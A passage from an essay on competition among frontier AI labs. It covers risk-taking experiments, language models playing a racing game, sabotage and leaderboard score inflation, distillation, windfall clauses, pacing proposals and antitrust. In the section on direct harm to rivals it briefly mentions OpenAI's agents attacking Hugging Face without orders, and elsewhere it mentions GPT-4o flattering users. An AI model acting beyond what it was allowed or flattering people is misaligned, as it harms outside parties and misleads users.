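The response to a rival's Unsafe move is the stronger result. It fits the trust problem described earlier, in which each side holds back only as long as the other does. The result about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is fragile. Its p-value rises to 0.113 if the analysis does not adjust for first-round choices. The pattern also reverses after a player's own Unsafe move, when a larger lead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the type of regression they had planned in advance for their question about attitudes to risk. In that regression, the p-values for the rival's move and the player's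 position were 0.057 and 0.064, both just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

They acknowledge that these patterns came from an exploratory search, and that each choice depends on the whole history of the game, so a rival's last move may not have caused the response. A more important limitation for the question of rank prizes is that every player had a rival and competed for the same prize, so the experiment could not measure whether a wider prize gap leads to more Unsafe play. A version that gave some pairs a prize of 100 and others a prize of 20 could test that.

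### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how seven language models played this game. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and 73% to 83% for Google's three Gemini models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human figure of 56%.

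Some models responded to the level of risk much more strongly than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe 100% of the time at a maximum risk of 10% and 54% of the time at 90%, but GPT-5-nano chose it between 12% and 15% of the time at all three risk levels.

Pham and colleagues also tested two of the models in games with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was in the lead, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85% of the time in any position. But when the prompt said that someone who likes risk ran GPT-5-nano's company, the model chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that the leaders were ahead because they had already chosen Unsafe more often. People's earlier risks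 can also affect their positions, which makes it hard to tell how their positions affect their choices.

The wording of the prompt mattered far more than position. Changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A lab that lets AI agents decide how thoroughly to test a model might therefore make them much more or less cautious through its instructions.

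It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly worked out the new state of the game after a move only 22% of the time. A model can't respond sensibly to falling behind if it has lost track of who is ahead.

### Who pays when a gamble fails

These settings differ from a frontier lab most in who bears the loss:

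| Setting | What the risk-taker can lose | What others can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Weightlifting | A lift and perhaps a medal | Nothing |
| Experimental AI race | Their earnings from the game | Nothing |
| Motor racing | The race, the car or their life | The same, if the crash involves them |
| Investment funds | Future fees or a job | Their savings |
| Frontier lab | The whole company | Potentially everything |

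Weightlifters and players in the experiment took risks even though they bore the whole loss themselves. A lab bears only part of the loss from a catastrophe, so it has less reason to avoid risk. Motor racing and investment funds are the closest comparisons in this respect, because others share the loss, but the evidence from both is weak.

The theory behind the experiment has the same limitation. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), a disaster takes away only the gains of developers who ignored safety. Suppose unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, and winning matters much more than earnings along the way. If ignoring safety carries a 33% to 78% risk of disaster, developers would do better if they were all careful, but unsafe work spreads anyway. Above 78%, fear of losing their own winnings makes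 them careful.

That upper limit disappears if the developer doesn't bear the full loss. If a disaster took only half of its winnings, the same calculation would favor unsafe work at any level of risk. An accident that badly hurts outsiders but leaves the lab in business could be an example.

A lab destroyed by a catastrophe would lose all of its winnings, but caution would still protect a lab less than it protects a player in the experiment. A careful lab can be harmed by the risks its rivals take, while a player who chooses Safe is never harmed by a rival's Unsafe moves.

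The public fares even worse. Lab B accepted 2.4 points of extra risk for a better chance of first place, which it gained at Lab A's expense. If the two labs' products are equally good, customers gain nothing from the change in rank but still bear their share of the risk.

Other differences suggest that labs would be more careful than the players. People may gamble with a £2 prize in a way they wouldn't with a company or with lives. A lab also has investors, staff and regulators who can object to a reckless plan, whereas each player decided alone and within two minutes.

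Timing could make labs take more risk or less. A weightlifter has six attempts and a fund manager has until the end of the year, so a contestant who is behind near the end must gamble or accept defeat. A lab that falls behind can usually try again with its next model, and the frontier labs exchanged first place several times in 2026. But a lab that believes the first company to automate AI research will stay ahead for good would see that race as its last chance to win. If it is also just behind the leader, it is in the position where weightlifters took the most risk.

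## Whether contestants harm rivals or inflate their own scores

A lab can move up the ranking without building a better model, either by damaging a rival's work or by making its own look better than it is. Economists call the first sabotage and the second cheating, although Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) note in *Sabotage in Contests* that illegally hurting an opponent is both.

### Why a wider prize gap rewards sabotage

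In Lazear and Rosen's tournament, the prize goes to whoever is ahead, so setting a rival back by a month is worth as much as gaining a month. A wider gap between the winner's and loser's prizes therefore raises the return to both sabotage and effort. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear 1989) concluded that employers who pay by rank should narrow the pay gaps among workers who compete with each other.

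In the two-lab tournament described earlier, a month's lead is worth $1 billion when the prize gap is $10 billion. Suppose each lab can also set the other back by s months at a cost of s²/2 billion dollars:

| Prize gap | Progress from effort | Progress lost to the rival's sabotage | Net progress | Cost per lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5 months | 1 month | 4 months | $3 billion |
| $15 billion | 7.5 months | 1.5 months | 6 months | $6.75 billion |

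Each lab still wins half the time. With the smaller gap, sabotage only adds $0.5 billion to each lab's costs and takes away a month of its progress.

A contestant gains less from sabotage when there are many rivals, because harming one helps all the others too. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, therefore calls it a "small number" phenomenon. If a lab lowers one rival's chance of winning by eight percentage points and the other labs gain equally, the saboteur gains eight points in a field of two, four in a field of three and only two in a field of five, but still bears the whole cost. Only a few labs compete for first place in AI, so their number does little to discourage sabotage, and it does nothing to discourage an act that harms every rival at once.

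### Sabotage in the laboratory and in sport

*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) used an experiment with 336 students to study sabotage, which people usually hide. Most played in groups of one employer and three workers for 30 rounds. The employer chose the total pay and the gap between the winner's prize and the two losers' prizes. Each worker then chose how much to spend on effort, which raised their own output, and on sabotage, which lowered the output of both colleagues.

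The smallest prize gap raised effort by about 7 units and sabotage by about 4, compared with equal pay. The largest gap, four times as wide, raised effort by 21 and sabotage by 8. Each unit of sabotage destroyed two units of output, one from each colleague, so at the largest gap sabotage cancelled almost four-fifths of the extra effort. Effort and sabotage both rose less steeply than the theory predicted.

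Raising everyone's pay without widening the gap increased effort by about 9 units and left sabotage unchanged. Sabotage fell from 9.5 units to 7.1 when the instructions called it "sabotage", and to 4.4 when the groups could exchange messages. When groups could talk, they often settled on high, equal pay, but the benefits of talking disappeared in the last round, when nobody had future cooperation to protect.

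In the 1990s, football leagues began to award three points for a win instead of two and kept one point for a draw, which doubled the gap between winning and drawing. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta compared league matches with matches that the same teams played in another competition, where the rewards had not changed. According to Harbring and Irlenbusch, the study measured effort by forwards and shots on goal, and sabotage by defenders and yellow cards. Effort and sabotage both tended to rise with the larger reward, and teams scored no more goals overall. Yellow cards are a reasonable sign of sabotage, but the number of defenders is a weaker one because fielding another defender is an ordinary tactic.

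From 2009, a judo fighter's first minor penalty no longer gave the opponent a score. Loukas Balafoutas, Florian Lindner and Matthias Sutter (2012) found that fighters at the world championships then broke up their opponents' attacks illegally much more often. This shows that contestants sabotage rivals more when the penalty is lighter, but it doesn't show how they respond to the gap between prizes.

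Sabotage can also consist of giving a rival an unfair review. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, asked 160 students to prepare letters and address envelopes by hand for 30 minutes, in groups of eight. All earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality, and in the tournaments the best worker also received $25. Afterwards, the students counted and graded each other's envelopes. A postal worker independently did the same, which allowed the researchers to measure bias:

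| How students earned money | Envelopes produced | Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | Adjusted for quality by other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per envelope | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament judged by a supervisor | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament judged by the supervisor and other students | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When the grades they gave each other affected the prize, students credited their competitors with about two fewer envelopes than the postal worker did. Nine times, a student reported that a competitor had produced none. The tournament increased work only when these grades did not affect the prize, though the effects on quality-adjusted output were statistically weak.

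The students' output fell largely because they expected unfair treatment. In the tournament with peer grading, only 60% thought the others would report their output correctly, and the drop in quality-adjusted output disappeared once Carpenter and colleagues accounted for these expectations. The expectation of sabotage can therefore reduce output even if no one commits it.

### Paying for rank when rank pays nothing

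People may want to finish first even if it earns them no money. Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, tested this with 585 French students, who received one euro per round whatever they did. The researchers put the students in new groups of three for each of ten rounds. In each round, the students had two minutes to decode numbers into letters, or they could read a magazine instead.

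Some students saw only their own score. Others also saw how they ranked in their group, and their later partners could see how often they had finished first and last. In two further versions, students could spend part of their pay after each round to change the ranking. One version let them buy up to 20 false points for themselves, and the other let them remove up to 20 points from each partner. Each point cost five cents. The average scores were:

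| Version | Score from work | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| Ranking | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Ranking, with false points for sale | 28.1 | 29.0 |
| Ranking, with sabotage for sale | 25.5 | 25.1 |

Ranking alone raised output by about a quarter. Letting people sabotage each other removed roughly two-thirds of that gain, nearly all of it because people worked less. The sabotage itself destroyed less than half a point per person. People who never sabotaged anyone also worked less, even in rounds when nobody had sabotaged them.

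In a typical round, 15% of students bought false points and 7% paid for sabotage when they had the option. In each version, about 35% did so at least once over the ten rounds. Students who bought false points spent an average of 28% of their pay for the round on them, and saboteurs spent 20%. Students inflated their scores even though their partners could see it, whereas saboteurs remained anonymous.

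The students' choices suggest that they wanted to rank higher and were not just bored or confused. Students who were not in first place bought more false points, and saboteurs targeted the person immediately above them or someone with the same score. Some also seem to have wanted revenge, since students sabotaged more after being sabotaged, even though they had new partners by then. The students who worked hardest tended to cheat and sabotage more.

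In other sessions, the screen showed a gold medal for the winner and a donkey hat for whoever came last. The share of students who sabotaged at least once rose to 51%, but these images did not make students work harder. Sabotage was about as common when students knew their partners' scores only approximately. Students sabotaged less when their partners came from the same school, but they bought more false points.

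If prestige has a similar effect at AI labs, sharing the money more equally would not remove every reason to cheat. But the students risked only a few cents and faced no punishment. A lab that sabotages a rival risks lawsuits and losing customers and staff, and its managers also have far more to gain from a high rank.

### Inflated scores on AI leaderboards

Leaderboards give AI labs an easy way to improve their apparent rank. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that a few large labs could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

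Testing many versions can inflate a score through luck alone. If 27 models are equally good and each rating has a random error of about 10 points, the best rating will be about 20 points too high on average. The leaderboard's operator, LMArena, replied that any developer could test models before release and that fresh votes soon remove a lucky advantage. That answers the concern about luck, but a lab can also gain a lasting advantage by using private tests to learn which style of answer wins votes.

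Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data. In their experiment, training on such data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

In April 2025, Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard. Meta had earned that rank with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the model it released. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and later ranked the released model 32nd.

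A wider prize gap might reduce some kinds of score inflation. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models contestants who can raise their scores through creative work or routine tuning, and gives the race to build language models as an example. It defines manipulation as doing more tuning, but no more creative work, because of the contest. In the model, larger rewards for the top ranks lead fewer contestants to manipulate, because tuning has diminishing returns and contestants have to turn to creative work to improve further.

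But in their model, steeper rewards can increase tuning as well as creative work. If AI makes tuning productive enough, all the contestants give up creative work. The model is also a poor guide to selective reporting, which takes a lab little effort and doesn't require a better AI model.

Score inflation can make AI less safe by making a race look closer than it is. A lab that mistakenly believes a rival has caught up may cut its testing short. Training models to win votes can also make them flatter people. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users, and said that a new training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed. But a lab that raises its rank through tuning may spend less on making models more capable, which would slow the race.

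### Taking a rival's outputs and staff

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" in September 2026. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that one US official considered distillation the main reason the Chinese labs had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

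Distillation shortens the leader's lead without making the copied model worse, as sabotage would. This could slow the race, because a lab has less reason to pay for an advance that others will soon copy. It could also speed up the race by bringing the labs closer together. The copy may also be more dangerous than the original, since a developer can reproduce a model's skills without its safeguards.

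Labs respond to competition by hiding what rivals could copy. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning and cited competitive advantage as one reason. Outside researchers could have used the full text to look for signs of deception.

Hiring a rival's staff can help the lab that hires them and hurt the one they leave. Suppose a team would add one month of progress to whichever of two labs employs it. Hiring the team from outside the industry gains a month's lead, worth $1 billion in the example above. Hiring it from the rival also takes a month of progress away from the rival, so the lead changes by two months and the hire is worth $2 billion, although the industry gets no new researchers. Labs may therefore pay more for a rival's employees than for equally good people elsewhere.

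When people change jobs, they take safety knowledge with them. Jan Leike joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI in 2024 and continued similar research there. But if labs respond to departures by telling employees less about their colleagues' projects, safety staff may find it harder to learn what the capability teams are doing.

Competition can also make labs publish less. In the two-lab example, if a lab publishes a method that saves its rival a month of work, it gives up $1 billion in expected prize money, even if the method makes both labs' models safer. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI and made approval harder. Current and former staff said the company had blocked a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavorably with rivals and another that described weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person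 close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. If the staff were right, competition led DeepMind to withhold information that could have helped others find dangers.

Fear of theft can also improve safety. A lab that protects its model from competitors makes the model harder for criminals to steal too, so the lab has a commercial reason to pay for some of the security its safety policy requires.

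### Direct harm to rivals

There is little public evidence that frontier labs deliberately damage each other's research. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but this is not an example because OpenAI had not ordered them to do it. The lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that labs don't sabotage each other, since saboteurs try to hide what they do.

The clearest public examples involve refusing to sell to a competitor. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. In August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, accusing it of breaking Anthropic's terms of service. Such refusals can slow a rival's work, but a company may also have ordinary reasons for refusing a customer.

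Limits on rivals' access to a model can affect safety if outsiders need that access to find its flaws. *Wired* reported that Anthropic promised to keep giving OpenAI access for safety evaluations. The two companies had tested each other's models for safety problems that summer and published the results in August. No prize depended on those results. In the envelope experiment, students graded each other slightly generously when they were paid only per envelope, and most harshly when their grades helped decide who won.

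## Flattening the prize and binding every lab to a common rule

A smaller gap between first and second prize would give labs less reason to rush, gamble or sabotage one another. In the earlier two-lab tournament, moving $2 billion from first prize to second cuts the gap from $10 billion to $6 billion, and each lab makes three months of progress instead of five. With more than two labs, the effect depends on which of the losers gets the money.

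### Splitting a prize among several ranks

In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2001) considered an organizer who has a fixed sum to award and wants to maximize total effort. Each contestant knows their own ability but not their rivals'. If each extra unit of effort is no harder than the one before, the organizer should put the whole sum into first prize. A second prize encourages weaker contestants, but it also makes losing less bad for the strongest, who reduce their effort by more than the weaker ones increase theirs. If each extra unit is harder than the last, several prizes may work better.

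In *Turning Up the Heat*, Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) studied equally able contestants whose costs rise in this way. They found that more unequal prizes lower average effort. With a single large prize, some contestants make enormous, inefficient efforts while others hardly try.

To make labs hurry less, one would apply these results in reverse, and they then seem to conflict. Moldovanu and Sela's result for steady costs implies splitting the prize, while Fang and colleagues' result implies leaving it whole.

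An invented example shows the effect of each kind of split. Three labs compete for $12 billion in an all-pay contest. In one version, each lab gets between zero and one dollar's worth of progress per dollar spent. Every value in that range is equally likely, and each lab knows only its own. In the other version, the labs are equal, and e months of progress cost (e²/10) billion dollars.

| First, second and third prizes ($ billion) | Labs with hidden differences: total progress | Equal labs: average progress | Equal labs: progress of the fastest |
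|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0, 0 | $6 billion worth | 5.5 months | 8.2 months |
| 8, 4, 0 | $4 billion worth | 6.0 months | 7.7 months |
| 6, 6, 0 | $3 billion worth | 6.1 months | 7.3 months |
| 6, 4, 2 | $2 billion worth | 4.2 months | 5.4 months |
| 4, 4, 4 | None | None | None |

In the first three rows, equal labs each spend $4 billion on average, however the money is divided between first and second place. Competition raises each lab's expected spending to the average prize minus the last prize. Splitting the money between first and second place helps the average lab get further, but the fastest lab doesn't get as far. That makes the race safer if the danger comes from the most advanced model, but probably not if every lab's work adds to the danger.

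Paying the lab in last place slows the labs in both versions. In the fourth row, a last prize of $2 billion halves what equal labs spend. This matters for AI because, on the OpenRouter marketplace, the steepest drop in usage comes below the leading group. If OpenAI and Anthropic shared their winnings between themselves, a lab at risk of falling out of that group would still have a strong reason to hurry. A payment for coming last would also attract companies that only wanted the payment, so it would have to be limited to labs already in the race.

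### Sharing the winnings

The labs could flatten the prize themselves by agreeing to give some of the money away. Under a windfall clause, a company promises to donate a large share of any extremely high profits it makes from AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020, mainly for the sake of fairness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines whether it could also make the race safer.

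They started from the model by Armstrong and colleagues in which everyone's capability is public, and the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity toward its rival, e. They then had the winner donate a share τ of the prize. Firms place some value on the causes that receive the money. A number d, which Bova and colleagues call donation enmity, is 0 if a firm values the donation as much as winning the money itself and 1 if the donation is worthless to it. The clause changes the firm's enmity to

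e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

Winner and loser get the same satisfaction from the donation, so they compete only for the part that the winner keeps. Suppose two bitter enemies (e = 1), with capabilities between 0 and 2, both promise to give away half the prize. Their formulas give:

| Value of donated money to the firms, compared with winning it | Safety level of a leader that is 0.3 ahead | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff, if a certain and safe win is 100 |
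|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 0.30 | 42% | 29 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 25% | 49 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 30% | 35 |
| Nothing | 0.30 | 42% | 15 |

Firms in the second and third rows expect to do better by pledging half their winnings, because they are less likely to lose everything. If they pledged the whole prize, nobody would have a reason to cut safety, and the risk would vanish. Both would gain from that pledge as long as they valued the donation more than 29% as much as winning. For five bitter enemies, who face a 67% chance of disaster, the threshold would be only 7%. Bova and colleagues likewise found that firms gain most from a clause when the race is most dangerous.

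The last row shows that a tax on half the winnings makes firms no safer if they don't care where the money goes, because it halves both what they could win and what they would lose in a disaster. This result assumes that firms would lose only their winnings in a disaster. Managers who also fear for their lives would become more cautious as the prize shrank.

Firms have to believe that their rivals will pay. Bova and colleagues suggest an assurance contract, which takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no firm handicaps itself by signing early. They also found that firms rarely want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities. But a leader far ahead has little danger left to remove, and in the third row, one more than 0.75 ahead would do better without the clause. A company that won an enormous prize might also become powerful enough to obstruct the courts meant to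 make it pay.

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. When it took outside investment in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their stake and reserved the rest for its nonprofit parent. In its 2025 restructuring it dropped the caps and issued ordinary shares, leaving the nonprofit with about a quarter of the company. O'Keefe and colleagues presented the windfall as a remote possibility, and a cap is easy to accept while that is true. By 2026 investors were paying for the chance of a windfall, so a lab that promised the windfall away would have found it harder to raise money.

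Transferring shares in advance is more credible than promising to share the winnings later, because a foundation that already owns a quarter of a lab doesn't depend on the goodwill of the lab's managers after they win. Labs could also own shares in each other. Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it would lose less than other labs if Anthropic came first. Such shareholdings flatten the prize directly, but they also worry competition authorities.

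### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter went further than sharing money. It said that if a safety-conscious project that shared the company's values came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The charter suggested that a better-than-even chance of success within two years might count as close.

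A leading lab can take more precautions when a rival drops out. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of one bitter enemy and 0.5 ahead of another chooses a safety level of 0.3. If the nearer rival drops out, the leader can raise that to 0.5. It can take every precaution only if the other rival drops out too, so a promise by one lab is worth much less than the same promise by all of them.

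But the promise can make labs hurry more before any of them gets close. Suppose the loser in the two-lab tournament has to provide help that costs it $2 billion and is worth $2 billion to the winner. The prize gap then widens from $10 billion to $14 billion, and each lab makes seven months of progress instead of five. Giving the loser shares in the winner would correct this.

OpenAI's charter didn't set a payment or name anyone to decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough to qualify. OpenAI could avoid its obligation by judging that no rival qualified, and outsiders would struggle to check that judgment. To make the promise credible, the labs would need a contract that named an outside judge, set a measurable trigger and fixed the loser's share in advance. They would have to sign it while each still thought it might win.

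### What one lab's restraint achieves

A lab that wants a slower race could limit its own capability research. Gan calculated what happens in the three-lab model when one lab does this and the other two choose their best response. If no lab holds back, all three put half their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Response of its two rivals | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three adopt the same limit | Share of the common rule's benefit |
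|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

Cutting the risk from 75% to 57% is a large achievement for one lab. Most of the reduction comes from removing the danger of its own research, which would lower the risk to about 61% even if its rivals carried on as before.

If one lab adopts the limit alone, its chance of winning the rank prize falls from one-third to about 1%. By Gan's payoff formula, the value it can expect to own drops by about a fifth, despite the better odds of survival. If all three labs adopt the limit, the value each can expect to own more than triples. A lab can therefore consistently call for a common rule while refusing to slow down alone.

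When one lab slows down a little, its rivals don't always do the same. Each rival becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, but its chance of winning also moves closer to even, where an extra month changes it most. Gan found that rivals slow down only if the rank prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each of the N labs keeps regardless of rank. That threshold is 3 times for three labs and 15 times for five, so slowing down a little is more likely to make rivals speed up when there are more labs.

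No government is likely to impose the 0.06% limit, but Gan also looked for the best common rule that delays the labs by no more than a year. That rule limits research to 7.7% of computing power and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

### Minimum safety budgets and open publication

Governments might find it easier to require labs to do more safety research than to make them do less capability research, but in Gan's model the safety requirement reduces risk less. If every lab must raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. A common limit on speed with the same safety share would lower it to 4%.

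This is partly because labs respond to better protection by racing faster. With a 25% safety share, they raise their capability research from 50% to 75% of computing power. In a separate calculation, Gan made safety research 25% more productive. The risk would have fallen to 63% if the labs had kept the same speed, but they sped up and it fell only to 66%. With larger improvements, speeding up cancelled between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

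The 54% figure is probably too pessimistic on this point. A lab that spends 25% of its computing power on safety and 75% on capability has no chips left for customers. The labs in Gan's model can do this because customer revenue doesn't enter their payoffs. Real labs need that revenue, so they could not speed up as much.

If all labs published every capability finding immediately, they would share one frontier and have no lead to protect. Each lab would bear all the danger its research added, since that research would advance every lab equally. Gan shows that labs would then choose the same pace as under a common rule, without anyone limiting their research.

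In practice, publication falls well short of this. If findings came out three months late, a lab could still hold a three-month lead. Labs could also keep their most valuable work private. Releasing a model's weights, as Moonshot does, lets others run the model but doesn't tell them everything about how to build the next one. Labs have no reason to publish voluntarily, since each would give up its own advantage.

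Foreign labs and criminals can also read published research. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the calculation and counts only the danger from AI that escapes human control, so a finding that helped someone build a weapon would not increase the risk as Gan calculates it. Immediate publication might therefore slow the leading companies while making AI more dangerous in other hands.

### Which proposals of 2026 would limit speed

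On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the Pacing the Frontier statement. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The signatories include Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, who lead research at OpenAI, and Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark and Chris Olah.

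The statement seeks the means to slow development if that becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It would not slow anyone by itself. Axios reported that OpenAI helped to shape the wording. In a response quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". A company can support that while still developing AI as fast as it can. Preparation still matters because a common rule needs inspectors and measurements, and governments can't create those during an emergency.

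*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pause the work concerned and notify other developers, which would then pause similar work. They would all resume once adequate safeguards were in place. Because rivals stop too, a lab loses less by admitting that its model is dangerous. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though respondents gave up nothing by agreeing.

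In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on September 4, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to immediately agree on a framework for pacing AI development. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The labs had no obligation to reply.

Days later, the head of a leading lab also called for slower progress (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He had long defended the race to the top, but now thought that investing in safety was not enough without also slowing capability. He added that the slower progress would "still seem fast".

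Two months after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and retook first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Gan's model predicts this of a lab that favors a common rule but doesn't yet have one. The release doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, since Fable 5.2 may have been nearly finished in September. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily to follow them.

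The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the most powerful signatories and sets no limit on speed. President Trump signed it on September 29 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company must have:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking other systems
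- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summarized its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

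Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because a lab gains as much as before by finishing early. This is true for a lab that passes its audits, but one that fails might have to stop and fix the problem, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, which could delay it by weeks. However, the accord doesn't define how much risk is too much, so each company decides when a problem is serious enough to stop. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but would still leave every lab free to choose its speed.

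### Antitrust law

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so an agreement among labs to slow down is open to challenge. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without weighing their benefits. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Felstead identifies output limits, market division and the exchange of sensitive information as possible problems for labs that cooperate on safety. A joint pause could look like a limit on output, and a promise to stop competing with a rival comes close to dividing a market.

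A safety motive may not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defense because it rested on the idea that competition itself was unreasonable. Labs would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement to slow down by saying that competition makes AI dangerous.

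Some kinds of cooperation are much safer legally. Gan notes that the Justice Department applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and to standards development. Labs can therefore probably share test methods, though even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise concerns. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of a lawsuit can deter useful cooperation, and proposes legislation and official guidance on what labs may do. Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024.

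Government attitudes only partly reassure labs. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reported that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, advised enforcers to be wary of intervening in AI because the market was competitive. Labs were overtaking each other on some benchmark every week, which he called "a blessing". An agreement to pace development would end much of that competition, so an official who shares his view might well oppose it.

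A law that limits every lab avoids most of these problems, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves. US courts also generally protect competitors who jointly lobby for a law. A petition to Washington, such as Pacing the Frontier, is therefore safer for the labs than a private pact.

### Protection for incumbents

Antitrust law exists because companies often prefer not to compete, and a safety agreement could give labs an excuse not to. Customers would then wait longer for better models, while the labs could save billions on research and keep their prices high. Each lab's expected value triples under Gan's common rule because of survival rather than higher prices, but that gain still gives the labs a selfish reason to support such a rule.

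The form of the rule affects how much customers lose. A limit on the share of computing power that goes to capability research frees chips to serve customers, who could get more use of today's models while waiting for better ones. A limit on sales or prices would not have this benefit. Gan therefore distinguishes rules on research from agreements on price or output. But Gan's model leaves out prices, so it can't show that customers would gain overall.

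A rule also has to account for differences in lab size. If each lab may spend 10% of its computing power on capability research, a lab with ten times as many chips can use ten times as much computing power for it. In Gan's model, where four times the computing power doubles the pace of research, the larger lab would advance about three times as fast and its lead would keep growing. Giving every lab the same absolute limit would let small ones catch up. That would be fairer to newcomers, but the race would be closer and labs would have more to gain from breaking the rule.

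Flattening the prize would make either version easier to defend. If the leader has already promised to give up much of its winnings, a rule that freezes the ranking is worth less to the leader, and rivals have less reason to resent the rule.

### Checking that labs comply

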